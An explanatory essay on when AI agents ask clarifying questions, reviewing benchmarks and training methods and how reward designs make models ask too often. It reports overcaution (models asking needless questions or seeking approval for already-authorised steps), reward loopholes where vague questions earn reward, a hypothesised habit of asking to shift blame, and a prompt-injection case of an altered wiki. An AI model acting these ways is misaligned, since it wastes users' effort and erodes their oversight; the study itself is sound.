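*LHAW*, another test from Scale AI, includes both necessary questions and ones an agent may not need to ask. It starts with complete tasks from three existing tests of tool use, office work and coding. A language model divides each task description into details about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the background. The model rates each detail by how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one, then prioritizes details that are important and hard to guess.

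The method can delete a detail or replace it with vague wording or a generic phrase. For example, an instruction to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue can become an instruction to change their colour, to use "a specific shade of blue", or to use "an appropriate color". The 285 published tasks use deletion. Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the versions with deletions and 19% of those with vague wording, possibly because a missing detail is easier to notice than an imprecise one.

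Agents then attempt each altered task several times. In 121 of the 285 tasks, they always failed without the missing detail. In 94 the outcome varied, and in the other 70 they reliably worked the detail out. Questions on those 70 tasks are the closest thing in *LHAW* to asking about something the agent could find out itself.

GPT-5.2 often asked about things it could have worked out itself. In the office tasks, it asked the user something in 58% of attempts when the missing detail could be inferred and in 74% when the detail was essential. When it had to write a plan first, those rates were 88% and 77%. Only 15 tasks had a detail that could be inferred, so the exact rates are uncertain, but GPT-5.2 clearly did little to distinguish the two kinds of task. It had been told that the task might be missing critical information and that a grader would look for exact answers, which encouraged it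 to ask.

A language model also reviewed the attempts in which agents asked questions. It looked for signs of over-clarification: repeated questions, questions the task description already answers, and three or more questions that help too little. The table shows how often each model asked questions, and how often the reviewer found over-clarification or under-clarification in those attempts.

| Model | Asked: tool use | Asked: office work | Asked: coding | Over-clarified | Under-clarified |
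|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not tested | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

GPT-5.2 over-clarified most, and it was the only model that did so more often than it under-clarified. The over-clarification rate may understate how often agents ask questions they could answer themselves, because the reviewer's checklist counts questions about inferable details as poor targeting instead. One attempt can also be labeled as both over-clarifying and under-clarifying, since an agent can ask several needless questions and still miss the one that matters. When Claude Opus 4.5 asked questions and still failed, the reviewer found over-clarification in 30% of attempts and under-clarification in 54%.

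GPT-5.2 asked often, which was wasteful on the tool-use tasks but useful on the coding tasks. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 percentage points more when they could question a user, but Claude gained more than twice as much per question. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points and reached 91%, while Claude rarely asked and stayed at 79%.

The way a prompt describes the user can change how often an agent asks questions. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 attempts when its prompt described the user as a busy executive, 186 when the prompt gave no description, and 266 when it described the user as sitting beside the agent, waiting to help. Compared with not asking, Claude completed an average of 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 percentage points more of each task. The first 62 additional questions added 6.6 points, and the next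 80 added 2.3. Claude asked least when the user was busy and it could infer the missing detail, at 0.22 questions per attempt, and most when the user was waiting and the detail was essential, at 0.99.

### Vague questions and bundled questions

In *ClarEval*, an agent that asks a generic question uses up a turn without learning anything. The benchmark has 750 short programming problems, each in three ambiguous versions, and a simulated user with prepared answers on a list of topics. A generic request for more details matches none of the topics, so the user says to follow standard best practices.

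In one *ClarEval* problem, the agent has to "organize" a list of items by their ID. GPT-5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items, then how to handle the ID, and took three turns to reach the sorting order. In a real project, the agent could probably have learned the structure by opening a file. *ClarEval* provides no project files, so it can't show whether an agent would have looked.

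*ClarEval* measures efficiency by the average turn on which the agent obtains each missing detail. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.49 turns and Qwen2.5-Coder 2.40. The average leaves out details the agent never obtains, so an agent that misses many of them can still look efficient. Aider, a coding program running GPT-5, averaged 1.58 turns but obtained only 40% of the missing technical details, compared with 95% for GPT-5-Coder.

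Much of GPT-5-Coder's advantage came from putting several questions in one message. *ClarEval* rewards this because it saves turns, but HiL-Bench gives a bundled question credit for at most one gap, and *LHAW* treats bundling as a fault because the user may not answer every part. The reviewer in *LHAW* found a problem with question quality in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something, most often bundling.

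Whether bundling helps depends on why the questions burden the user. If the main problem is the interruption, one message with three short questions is better than three separate messages. If the questions are hard to answer or depend on one another, asking them separately may be easier for the user, and early answers may make later questions unnecessary. An agent also can't bundle questions about gaps it hasn't found yet, so it may have to interrupt the user again even if it starts by asking everything it knows to ask.

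## Why does training a model to ask make it ask too often?

A model that guesses too much can start asking too many questions once it is trained to ask for clarification. This happens mainly when the training includes few requests that need no question, or when it rewards useful questions more than it penalises needless ones. It doesn't always happen, since the same training method left one model asking on 26% of clear requests and another on only 3%.

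### Training without clear requests

A model can only learn when not to ask if its training includes requests that need no question. Some training sets contain no such requests, because researchers create every example by removing details from a complete request.

*When and What to Ask* introduces a test, AskBench, and a training method of this kind. A language model removes or blurs important details in math and medical questions and lists what it took out. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, then trains on the altered questions in conversations of several turns, while a larger model plays the user and scores each turn.

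| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks a question that targets nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | +1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

These scores give the model little incentive to answer early. If they add up over the conversation, asking a pointless question and then answering wrongly loses 1.8 points, while answering immediately loses 2. This incentive makes sense when every request lacks necessary information, but the model is never trained on requests it should answer immediately.

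On requests with missing details, the training raised accuracy from 33% to 62%, and the model kept asking after it had everything it needed in only 3% of conversations. On IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks, the trained model asked questions on 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65%, but it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%.

The direct-answer rates are all multiples of one eighth, so the test may include only eight clear tasks, and the drop may come from three of them. Still, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the untrained Qwen model answered every clear task directly. *When and What to Ask* treats the drop as a bias toward caution that developers can adjust, and counts needless questions as a secondary measure.

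A second version of the model was trained on questions containing confident false claims, which it had to correct before answering. On such requests, it corrected every claim and then asked something unnecessary in 46% of conversations, compared with 1% before training. A sample conversation suggests one reason. The user mentions metformin, a diabetes drug, but is wrong about how it works. The assistant corrects the mistake, then asks whether the user really meant metformin. The user had already named the drug, so the assistant could have given the correction and the answer in one message.

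### Simulated users who always help

Models usually train with patient simulated users. Each useful reply makes a correct final answer more likely, so a model scored only on its answer gains from asking and loses nothing.

STaR-GATE (Andukuri et al., 2024) is an early example of learning from such conversations. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai et al., 2025) describes the method as generating conversations, keeping the ones with the highest rewards, and training the model to imitate them. The rewards show which conversations ended well, but not which questions helped. If a successful conversation contains one useful question and two needless ones, the model learns to imitate all three.

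Mukherjee and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses how many questions to ask needs a penalty for long conversations, because without one it "could ask clarifying questions forever".

The reliability of the simulated user also affects how much a model learns to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions about companies' financial reports. They repeated the training with three language models playing the user, each given the user's intended meaning.

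| Simulated user | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 22.0% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.2% | 13.0% | 67.7 |

In a check of eight conversations, the 7B simulated user's replies matched its intended meaning every time, and the 3B user's did so once. The model trained with the 3B user asked questions about half as often as the one trained with the 7B user, on both clear and ambiguous requests. Real users probably fall between the two, so training with a perfectly informed user may make questions seem more useful than they are.

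Making simulated users worse is not much of a remedy, though, because it also lowered the answer score. And training with patient users doesn't always make a model ask too often, as the image-prompt study described earlier showed.

### From never asking to asking too often

CIGAsk, a method from Li and colleagues, shows how training can make a model ask too often or too rarely. Their main dataset, PACIFIC, consists of questions about financial tables and text, and 16% of them are ambiguous. One ambiguous question asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019.

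When a prompt let the untrained Qwen2.5 7B choose between asking and answering, it asked a question on 41% of the clear requests, more often than on the ambiguous ones (33%).

In the first, supervised stage of training, the model learned to imitate about 1,300 written conversations that showed how to clarify a request. Afterwards, neither it nor a smaller 3B model asked a question on any of the 1,952 test requests, even the ambiguous ones. The model's answers improved, but it had gone from asking unnecessary questions to not asking necessary ones.

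Supervised training doesn't always have this effect. On AskBench, a model trained only to imitate examples asked needless follow-up questions in 11% of conversations, compared with 3% for the model trained with rewards. Those examples came from requests with missing details, which may explain the difference.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that imitation cannot teach a model when not to ask, because the model is trained only on the cases someone recorded. The CIGAsk result suggests a broader problem. A model that copies conversations gets no feedback on what happens when it asks or stays silent, so it can end up asking too often or too rarely.

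### The rewards in CIGAsk

To get the model asking questions again, Li and colleagues trained it with three rewards. The first scores the final answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with the correct answer.

The second, Counterfactual Information Gain, measures how much a reply helped. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with the user's reply in the conversation and with the reply removed:

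information reward = 0.3 × [log P(correct answer, with reply) − log P(correct answer, without reply)]

The difference in brackets can't go below −0.5 or above 2, so the reward for a question is between −0.15 and 0.6. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the reward is 0.33.

The third, the Asymmetric Ambiguity Bonus, depends on whether the request was ambiguous and whether the model asked anything.

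| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The zero in the corner makes the bonus favour asking. Suppose the model thinks a request is ambiguous with probability p. The expected bonus is:

- if it asks: 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p)
- if it doesn't ask: −0.3p

Asking has the higher expected bonus when p is greater than one third. If the model also received 0.3 for not asking about a clear request, the second line would be −0.3p + 0.3(1 − p), and asking would have the higher expected bonus only when p was greater than one half.

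The model's bonus is 0.6 lower when it misses an ambiguity than when it asks about it, and 0.3 lower when it asks a needless question than when it doesn't ask. One missed ambiguity therefore lowers the bonus as much as two needless questions.

Making the bonus larger or smaller doesn't move the threshold, because all the values change together. When Li and colleagues changed the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the model asked questions on 17.5% and 18.8% of clear requests, compared with 26.0% at 0.3. These rates show no steady trend, which fits the calculation, although each comes from a single training run.

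The other rewards can lower the threshold for asking. If asking about an ambiguous request also raises the answer score by 0.3, and asking about a clear one leaves that score unchanged, then asking increases the model's expected reward whenever the chance that the request is ambiguous is above 25%.

One step in the training reduces this asymmetry. The training compares five attempts at the same request and rescales their total rewards to a common spread. If the attempts differ only in the bonus, rescaling makes the gap of 0.6 on an ambiguous request the same size as the gap of 0.3 on a clear one, which returns the threshold to one half. Answers usually differ in quality too, so some of the asymmetry should remain. One third is therefore the threshold implied by the bonus as written, and the model's actual threshold could be higher or lower.

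The bonus also doesn't depend on how many questions the model asks, so once the model has asked one needless question about a clear request, the bonus gives it no reason to avoid a second or third.

### Needless questions per hundred requests

To see what each reward contributed, Li and colleagues trained versions of the model without one or both of the added rewards. The last three columns of the table apply the results to 100 requests, 16 of them ambiguous, as in PACIFIC. Each request on which the model asked counts as one question, and every question about an ambiguous request counts as useful.

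| Rewards added to the answer score | Answer score | Asked on ambiguous | Asked on clear | Useful questions | Needless questions | Needless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 68% |
| Information reward | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 53% |
| Ambiguity bonus | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 12.2 | 14.0 | 53% |
| Both | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 14.0 | 21.8 | 61% |

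With both rewards, the model asks about 14 useful questions and 22 needless ones, so roughly 60% are needless. It is more than three times as likely to ask about an ambiguous request as about a clear one, but clear requests are far more common.

The needless share alone can be misleading. It was even higher without the added rewards, at 68%, but that version asked only about four questions per hundred requests. A user would hardly notice three needless questions in a hundred requests but would certainly notice 22.

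Whether the trade was worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Compared with the version that had neither reward, the full version asked 12.6 more useful questions and 18.9 more needless ones, or 1.5 extra needless questions for each extra useful one. Most people would probably accept that if a wrong figure might end up in a financial report. Adding the information reward to the bonus is harder to justify, because it led to 1.8 more useful questions and 7.8 more needless ones. But it also raised the answer score by 5 points, partly because the questions were better.

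By the signal-detection measures described earlier, the model's sensitivity to ambiguity was 0.45 without the added rewards and 1.78 with both, so the training did teach it to recognise ambiguity. Most of that gain came with the bonus, which alone gave a sensitivity of 1.68. Adding the information reward mainly made the model readier to ask, moving the criterion from +0.13 to −0.25.

A low threshold doesn't fully explain the needless questions. If a model's estimates are accurate and it asks only when the chance of ambiguity is above one third, then more than a third of the requests it asks about will be ambiguous, and usually well over a third. Only 39% of the requests that the full version of CIGAsk asked about were ambiguous, so either other rewards had lowered its threshold or it often mistook clear requests for ambiguous ones.

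Li and colleagues used the same method and settings to train two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Zephyr 7B, and the results suggest that recognition matters a lot.

| Model | Answer score | Asked on ambiguous | Asked on clear | Needless share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.4 | 81.3% | 3.1% | 17% |
| Zephyr 7B | 70.9 | 71.2% | 4.4% | 24% |

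Gemma identified nearly as many of the ambiguous requests as Qwen but asked about far fewer of the clear ones. Rewards that favour asking therefore make over-asking more likely, but not inevitable. Each of the three models' results comes from a single training run, and another run with Qwen might have produced a noticeably different rate of questions about clear requests.

Li and colleagues argue that CIGAsk doesn't cause over-asking, because the trained Qwen model rarely asked for clarification on two sets of questions it hadn't seen in training. It asked on 5.6% of 500 questions from TriviaQA and 9.4% of 500 from NQ Open. When the trained and original models both had to answer these questions directly, they were about equally accurate.

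These low rates show that the model doesn't ask about everything, but they aren't false-alarm rates, because the test doesn't separate clear questions from ambiguous ones. Some of the questions needed clarifying, such as one about who won an Oscar "this month". AmbigNQ, another dataset in the same study, comes from the same source as NQ Open, and 79% of its questions are ambiguous. If NQ Open has a similar share, a model that asks for clarification on only 9.4% of the questions misses most of the ambiguous ones. The model may have learned to ask mainly about financial questions, where the missing detail is often a year or a period.

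### Paying for each relevant question

A reward can also encourage needless questions if it adds more for a useful question than it subtracts for a needless one. Trinh and colleagues used such a reward to train Qwen3 32B on tasks from HiL-Bench, their test of agents that have to ask for missing facts. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of each kind.

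A question that targeted a missing fact earned 0.3. A question that was irrelevant, or that repeated a settled point, lost 0.1. If q is the probability that a question is relevant, its expected reward is:

0.3q − 0.1(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 25%, so the model gains from asking even if nearly three in four questions miss.

The model also earned a final reward equal to the share of missing facts it had found. Tasks had an average of 3.8 missing facts, so each one found added about 0.26. This lowered the threshold to about 15%, which means that asking raised the total reward even when the model asked more than five irrelevant questions for each relevant one. Trinh and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small to encourage the model to try different questions.

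The reward doesn't count whether the agent completes the task. An agent that solved a task without asking would score zero, while one that asked about every gap and then wrote useless code would get the highest score. This matters less in HiL-Bench than it would elsewhere, because its tasks are almost impossible to complete without the missing facts.

Despite the low threshold, the training improved both question precision and recall on new tasks. It also raised the share of tasks the model solved in at least one of three attempts. The version trained on database tasks also improved on coding tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller than those from training on the same kind of task.

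Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself. The higher precision supports this, because a model that had merely become more willing to ask would probably have asked a larger share of irrelevant questions.

But every training and test task had three to five gaps. A model that learned to expect several gaps in any task and became good at finding them would do just as well. It might keep looking for something to ask about even when a task is complete. Running the trained model on the original, complete versions of the test tasks would show whether it does.

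### Questions that draw long answers

Some methods reward a question for the information it brings in, without checking whether that information leads to a better result. This makes them useful for tasks with no single correct answer, but they can also reward a broad question such as "Could you tell me more?", which can draw a long reply that changes what the agent does without giving it the information it needs.

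*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reward and checks for the loophole. After each reply, the method compares the probability the agent gave its next action with the probability it would have given that same action if the reply had been "No information found." The message that drew the reply earns a larger reward the more the real reply raised that probability.

They also prove that if a request has M equally likely meanings, an agent that always identifies the right one must collect a total information reward of at least log M on average. This minimum is 1.39 for four meanings and 0 for a clear request, which has only one. But the agent can collect more than the minimum, because it is rewarded for any reply that makes its next action more likely, including a reply to a question about a clear request.

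InfoPO changes the weight of the information reward during training to keep the agent focused on its task. The agent attempts each task five times. If all five attempts get about the same score, the task score can't show which was better, so the information reward gets more weight. When the scores differ, it gets less. Kong and colleagues call this a variance gate. At the start of training Qwen2.5 7B on the customer-service test τ²-bench, all five attempts scored the same on 76% of tasks, so the information reward had a lot of influence early on.

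They then compared targeted questions, such as a request for an order number, with generic ones, such as "How can I help you today?"

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among those turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
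| Average information reward for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions received more reward than targeted ones. Conversations grew by about three turns, and the agent's messages became a third longer. This is good evidence that a reward for information can teach a model to ask vague questions when little else discourages them.

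The gate made targeted questions earn more than generic ones, reversing the earlier order, but generic questions still earned more than half as much. How much this encourages generic questions depends on what the other turns earn, because training favours turns that earn more than the average for the same task. The check also doesn't test whether targeted questions were necessary, so an agent that asks for an order number it could have looked up still counts as asking a targeted question.

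Too much weight on the information reward also hurt results. Performance was stable with a weight between 0.1 and 0.5 but dropped sharply at 2. When the agent received only the information reward, its average score across all tests was 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the full method and 0.27 before training.

CIGAsk is less prone to this problem because it rewards a reply only for making the known correct answer more likely. Its simulated user also has instructions to push back on vague questions instead of telling the model everything. But the method needs a correct answer for every training request, which is hard to supply for a task such as planning a holiday.

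### Making needless questions cost more

The most direct remedy is to change the balance between the reward for a useful question and the penalty for a needless one. If a useful question gains b compared with staying silent, and a needless one loses c, asking pays when the probability that it is useful is greater than:

c ÷ (b + c)

In the CIGAsk bonus, b is 0.6 and c is 0.3, which gives a threshold of one third. Doubling c, the penalty for asking about a clear request, to 0.6 would raise the threshold to one half. In the HiL-Bench training, raising the penalty for an irrelevant question from 0.1 to 0.3 would also give a threshold of one half, or about 35% if the reward for finding more of the gaps is included.

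How often a model should ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess does, which varies by product. Berant and colleagues trained a steerable model that takes the penalty for asking a question as an input, so the balance isn't fixed in training.

Too high a penalty for asking could again produce a model that never asks. But when training rescales rewards within a group of attempts, even a small penalty per question can discourage needless ones. If all the attempts at a clear request give the same correct answer, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and rescaling enlarges that difference. On an ambiguous request, the answers are likely to differ in quality, so a small penalty hardly matters. Li and colleagues added a penalty of 0.03 per turn for one of their other datasets, but their main results for it include only the answer score, so the penalty's effect on needless questions is unclear.

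Mukherjee and colleagues instead propose a discount for each turn. They multiply the quality of the final answer by γⁿ, where n is the number of questions and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an answer gets 90% of its usual reward after one question and 81% after two.

The discount discourages a question most when the model would probably have been right without it. A model with a 95% chance of being right would earn 0.95 on average by answering, and at most 0.9 by asking first, so it should never ask. A model with a 10% chance would lose almost nothing by asking. If it predicted that a question would raise that chance to 12%, it would ask, because its average reward would rise from 0.10 to 0.108. A discount could therefore leave many needless questions on hard requests, where the model lacks knowledge that the user can't supply. It could also prevent useful questions before an irreversible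 action, unless the reward reflects the stakes.

Mukherjee and colleagues gave every conversation in their experiments three steps, so the model couldn't benefit from stopping early. The results show that their training method can improve answers, but the experiments don't test the discount.

A third approach is to penalise only repeated questions. Lin and colleagues do this in AgentAsk, a module that checks the messages language-model agents send one another and asks for clarification when something seems wrong. It keeps a running count of recent questions. The first is free, and each one after that adds to the penalty:

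penalty = λ × max(number of recent questions − 1, 0)

Here λ sets the severity of the penalty, which should curb long chains of questions but not a single needless one. Another part of the reward may even encourage a needless question. AgentAsk gains a point if it asks a question and no further clarification is needed, loses a point if more is needed, and gets nothing for staying silent. As written, this rewards a question about a message that was clear from the start, because a clear message needs no further clarification either. The reward for completing the overall task doesn't clearly discourage such a question if the answer does no harm.

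AgentAsk raised accuracy by up to 4.69% and added less than 10% to cost and delay, so it didn't flood the other agents with questions. But a person may find even one needless question annoying, and a penalty that starts with the second question would then come too late.

Adding clear requests to the training data addresses the problem more directly than limiting repetition, because the model can then learn that it is sometimes right not to ask. The mix of clear and unclear requests should also resemble what the assistant will meet in use. PACIFIC is better than AskBench in this respect, since 84% of its requests are clear, but Qwen still asked clarifying questions about a quarter of the clear ones.

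The CIGAsk bonus also needs every request to be labeled as ambiguous or not. Li and colleagues suggest that where labels are missing, a model could estimate ambiguity from how much its answers vary when it tries the same request several times. But the trivia tests by Baan and colleagues showed that a model's answers also vary when it doesn't know the answer. A bonus based on variation could therefore reward the model for asking clarifying questions when the request is clear but it doesn't know the answer.

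## When does a question pass the assistant's decision to the user?

An assistant sometimes asks the user to make a decision rather than supply a fact. If it asks "Which year do you mean?", it keeps the work, but if it asks "Shall I delete these files?", the user becomes responsible for what happens next. Asking the user to decide is appropriate when the decision depends on their preferences or authority, or when a mistake would be hard to undo. When the assistant is better placed to decide, or the user can only say yes, asking just shifts responsibility. Training could encourage such questions, but none of the experiments described so far shows models asking in order to avoid blame.

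### Whose decision is it?

OpenAI (2025) gives two examples of proper questions in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In one, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show the user the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user knows which newsletters they want to keep, and archiving makes a mistake in the rest of the job easy to reverse.

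In the other example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The assistant sets out a plan, including a total budget of $4,000, and asks whether it can start booking if it finds an itinerary that fits, so one approval covers all the bookings. The user hadn't mentioned a budget, and the assistant has no authority to set one. It fills a smaller gap itself by assuming the user prefers non-stop flights.

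The London question is a borderline case because the user had already written "Go ahead and book everything". Some travellers would find the extra check annoying, but it is easier to justify than most confirmation questions because the bookings cost money and may be hard to cancel.

The need for permission also limits the cost-benefit rule described earlier. If the user is certain to say yes, their answer can't change the plan, so the question has no value as information. But the assistant may still need permission to spend the user's money. Once the user has given that permission, the assistant doesn't need to ask for it again.

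Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for developers, describes such redundant questions. On long tasks, the model sometimes stops to ask "Shall I apply this?" about a step the original request already covered, and the user has to reply "go ahead" before it continues. Anthropic considers these pauses suitable when the user is working alongside the model, but wasteful when the user has left it to finish the task alone.

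### Examples from coding and medicine

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to speed up a sales report that takes a minute to load. The agent could either add an index, which helps a database find records faster, or delete orders more than seven years old.

If the agent asks the owner which type of index they prefer, it shifts responsibility to them. The agent can try both types on a copy of the database and time them, while the owner would probably have to guess. If the report is still slow afterwards, the owner will have chosen a remedy they had no real way to evaluate.

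The agent is right to ask whether the shop still needs the old orders. The answer may depend on tax rules, warranties or a dispute with a customer, and the agent may not find any of these in the code. Deleting the orders could also be irreversible.

A sample instruction in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* similarly encourages the model to edit files and run tests without asking, but tells it to ask before deleting files, dropping database tables, or changing systems that other people use. By that standard, the agent can test an index on its own copy but should ask before adding one to the shop's live database. It can usefully ask the owner when to make the change, since the owner knows when the shop is quiet.

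A parent might ask an assistant how much of an over-the-counter fever medicine to give a toddler. The assistant should ask for the child's age and weight if the parent hasn't given them, because the dose depends on them and the parent can supply them. If it asks whether the parent would prefer the lower or higher end of a dose range, it leaves the parent with a medical judgment they can't make.

Anthropic gives developers an instruction for this case that has Claude ask for both facts if it has neither, then report the dose from the product's label. If Claude can search the web, it also checks the label against an official copy. Otherwise, it gives no dose from memory and refers the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The referral also hands back a decision, but to a better source than the assistant's memory.

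The instruction applies only if the person says the medicine is for a child. This lets Claude avoid many needless questions about who the medicine is for, but it may miss a parent who doesn't mention the child.

### What happens to the person who approves

A request for approval protects the user only if they consider it. OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that repeated confirmations for trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", a problem called approval fatigue. So besides taking a few seconds to answer, a needless permission request can make the user less careful about the next one.

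Approval rates can't show whether users have stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 100 permission requests, five of them for harmful actions. A careful user approves 95 and blocks the five harmful ones. A user who clicks "yes" every time approves all 100. Their approval rates are close, but only the first user is protected. A test of approval fatigue would need to include harmful requests and measure how many the user catches, ideally both early and late in a long session.

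Users can catch more mistakes when an agent asks less often. Suppose a task has 40 steps, two of them risky, and the user blocks a risky step whenever they read the request properly. If the agent asks about every step and the user properly reads a quarter of the requests, they will block an average of 0.5 risky steps. If the agent asks only about steps it considers risky and recognises 80% of the risky ones, a user who reads every request properly will block an average of 1.6.

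Under these assumptions, asking selectively is better as long as the agent recognises more than a quarter of the risky steps. The figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends on how well the agent recognises risk. An agent that is very bad at this should ask about more steps, even though the user will read a smaller share of the requests.

OpenAI's alternative to approving every step is an agreed "scope of autonomy". The user and the assistant settle in advance which goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop for approval. The assistant then works within those limits until a set time and must ask again before going beyond them, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. This works only if the user understands the scope they are approving. If the scope is vague, they could carelessly approve many steps at once instead of one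 at a time.

Approval also affects who gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology. Her examples include accidents involving aircraft autopilots, so applying the idea to AI assistants extends it. A shop owner who approves an index they don't understand is in a similar position, because the log records their consent to a decision the agent made.

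A good request for approval includes any facts that might lead the user to refuse. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, which an attacker has altered. The assistant reports that the instructions include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access, explains that this is unusual, and asks for confirmation. If it had asked only "Shall I apply the security updates?", the user would probably have said yes.

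### Does training encourage responsibility-shifting questions?

The argument that a question passes the assistant's decision to the user is based on how people and programs score replies. They can easily mark a wrong answer as wrong, but a question is rarely wrong in the same way. A model that is unsure can therefore avoid a bad score by asking, whether or not the user knows the answer.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and a question scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is 2p − 1, so asking scores better whenever p is below 50%. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 3, the average becomes 4p − 3, and asking scores better whenever p is below 75%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the user can help, so the model gains as much by asking the shop owner about index types as about the old orders.

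Some training scores questions more leniently than answers. In the AskBench training described earlier, the model lost fewer points for asking a pointless question than for answering too early. But if a scorer looks for a finished answer and treats a question as a failure, the model has no incentive to ask.

Most assistants ask too little by default, which is the main evidence against the argument. If ordinary training strongly rewarded them for passing decisions to the user, they would probably ask more. A narrower version could still be true, in which models answer most requests directly but ask before making a change. The permission questions from Claude Fable 5.1 fit that version, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as training on conversations where a programmer approves each step, or general caution about changing files.

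OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can teach unintended behaviour, and that a model can give the right output in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model could learn to ask before risky actions because asking avoided penalties, not because the user's answer helped. Models that learned to ask for either reason would behave the same way until a user had no useful answer to give.

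An experiment could separate them by raising the penalty for errors while keeping the ambiguity of the requests fixed, then checking whether the model asks more. The user's replies would have to be useless, for instance because the user approves whatever the assistant proposes, since an assistant should ask more useful questions when mistakes matter more. The experiment would also vary whether the user's approval excuses the assistant from the penalty.

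The table shows the average scores for an assistant whose proposal is right 70% of the time. A right result scores 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

| Penalty for a wrong result | Acts without asking | Asks, and approval doesn't cancel the penalty | Asks, and approval cancels the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Asking never improves the result here. When the assistant remains liable for mistakes, asking lowers its score by 0.1 at either penalty. When approval cancels the penalty (the last column), asking raises the score by 0.2 at the lower penalty and 0.8 at the higher one. A model that asked more when approval cancels the penalty, especially at the higher penalty, would be asking to avoid the penalty.

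Telling a model about these scores in a prompt would test how it responds to a stated incentive. To test whether training creates the habit, researchers would have to train separate copies of a model under the two scoring rules, then compare them on new tasks that mention no penalties. If one copy handed decisions back to the user more often, that would show the scoring rule had taught it to do so. Researchers wouldn't need to settle whether a model can want to avoid blame.

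### The developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their assistants to decide minor matters themselves and to be more careful when an action is hard to reverse. The two companies differ more on how much ambiguity an assistant should tolerate before asking.

The October 2025 Model Spec says that when a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. The assistant should generally assume users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. The spec also says that an agent unsure of the user's goals should be more cautious and try to minimise irreversible harm.

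OpenAI also lists three situations in which the assistant should lean towards asking before any action that could have bad consequences. The instruction may conflict with what the user seems to want, it may contain a mistake such as a missing "not", or it may have come from somewhere else, such as text the user pasted without reading. In all three, it is unclear both what the user meant and whether they authorized the action.

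The assistant has options besides asking. OpenAI recommends making a backup, doing a dry run, or choosing a method the assistant can reverse by itself. For the shop, the agent could move the old orders to an archive. If the report then loads quickly and the owner can restore the orders at any time, the decision about whether to delete them can wait.

Claude's constitution treats checking in more than necessary on simple agent tasks as a fault. It also says that pausing for human confirmation is generally most likely to be worthwhile right before a potentially destructive action.

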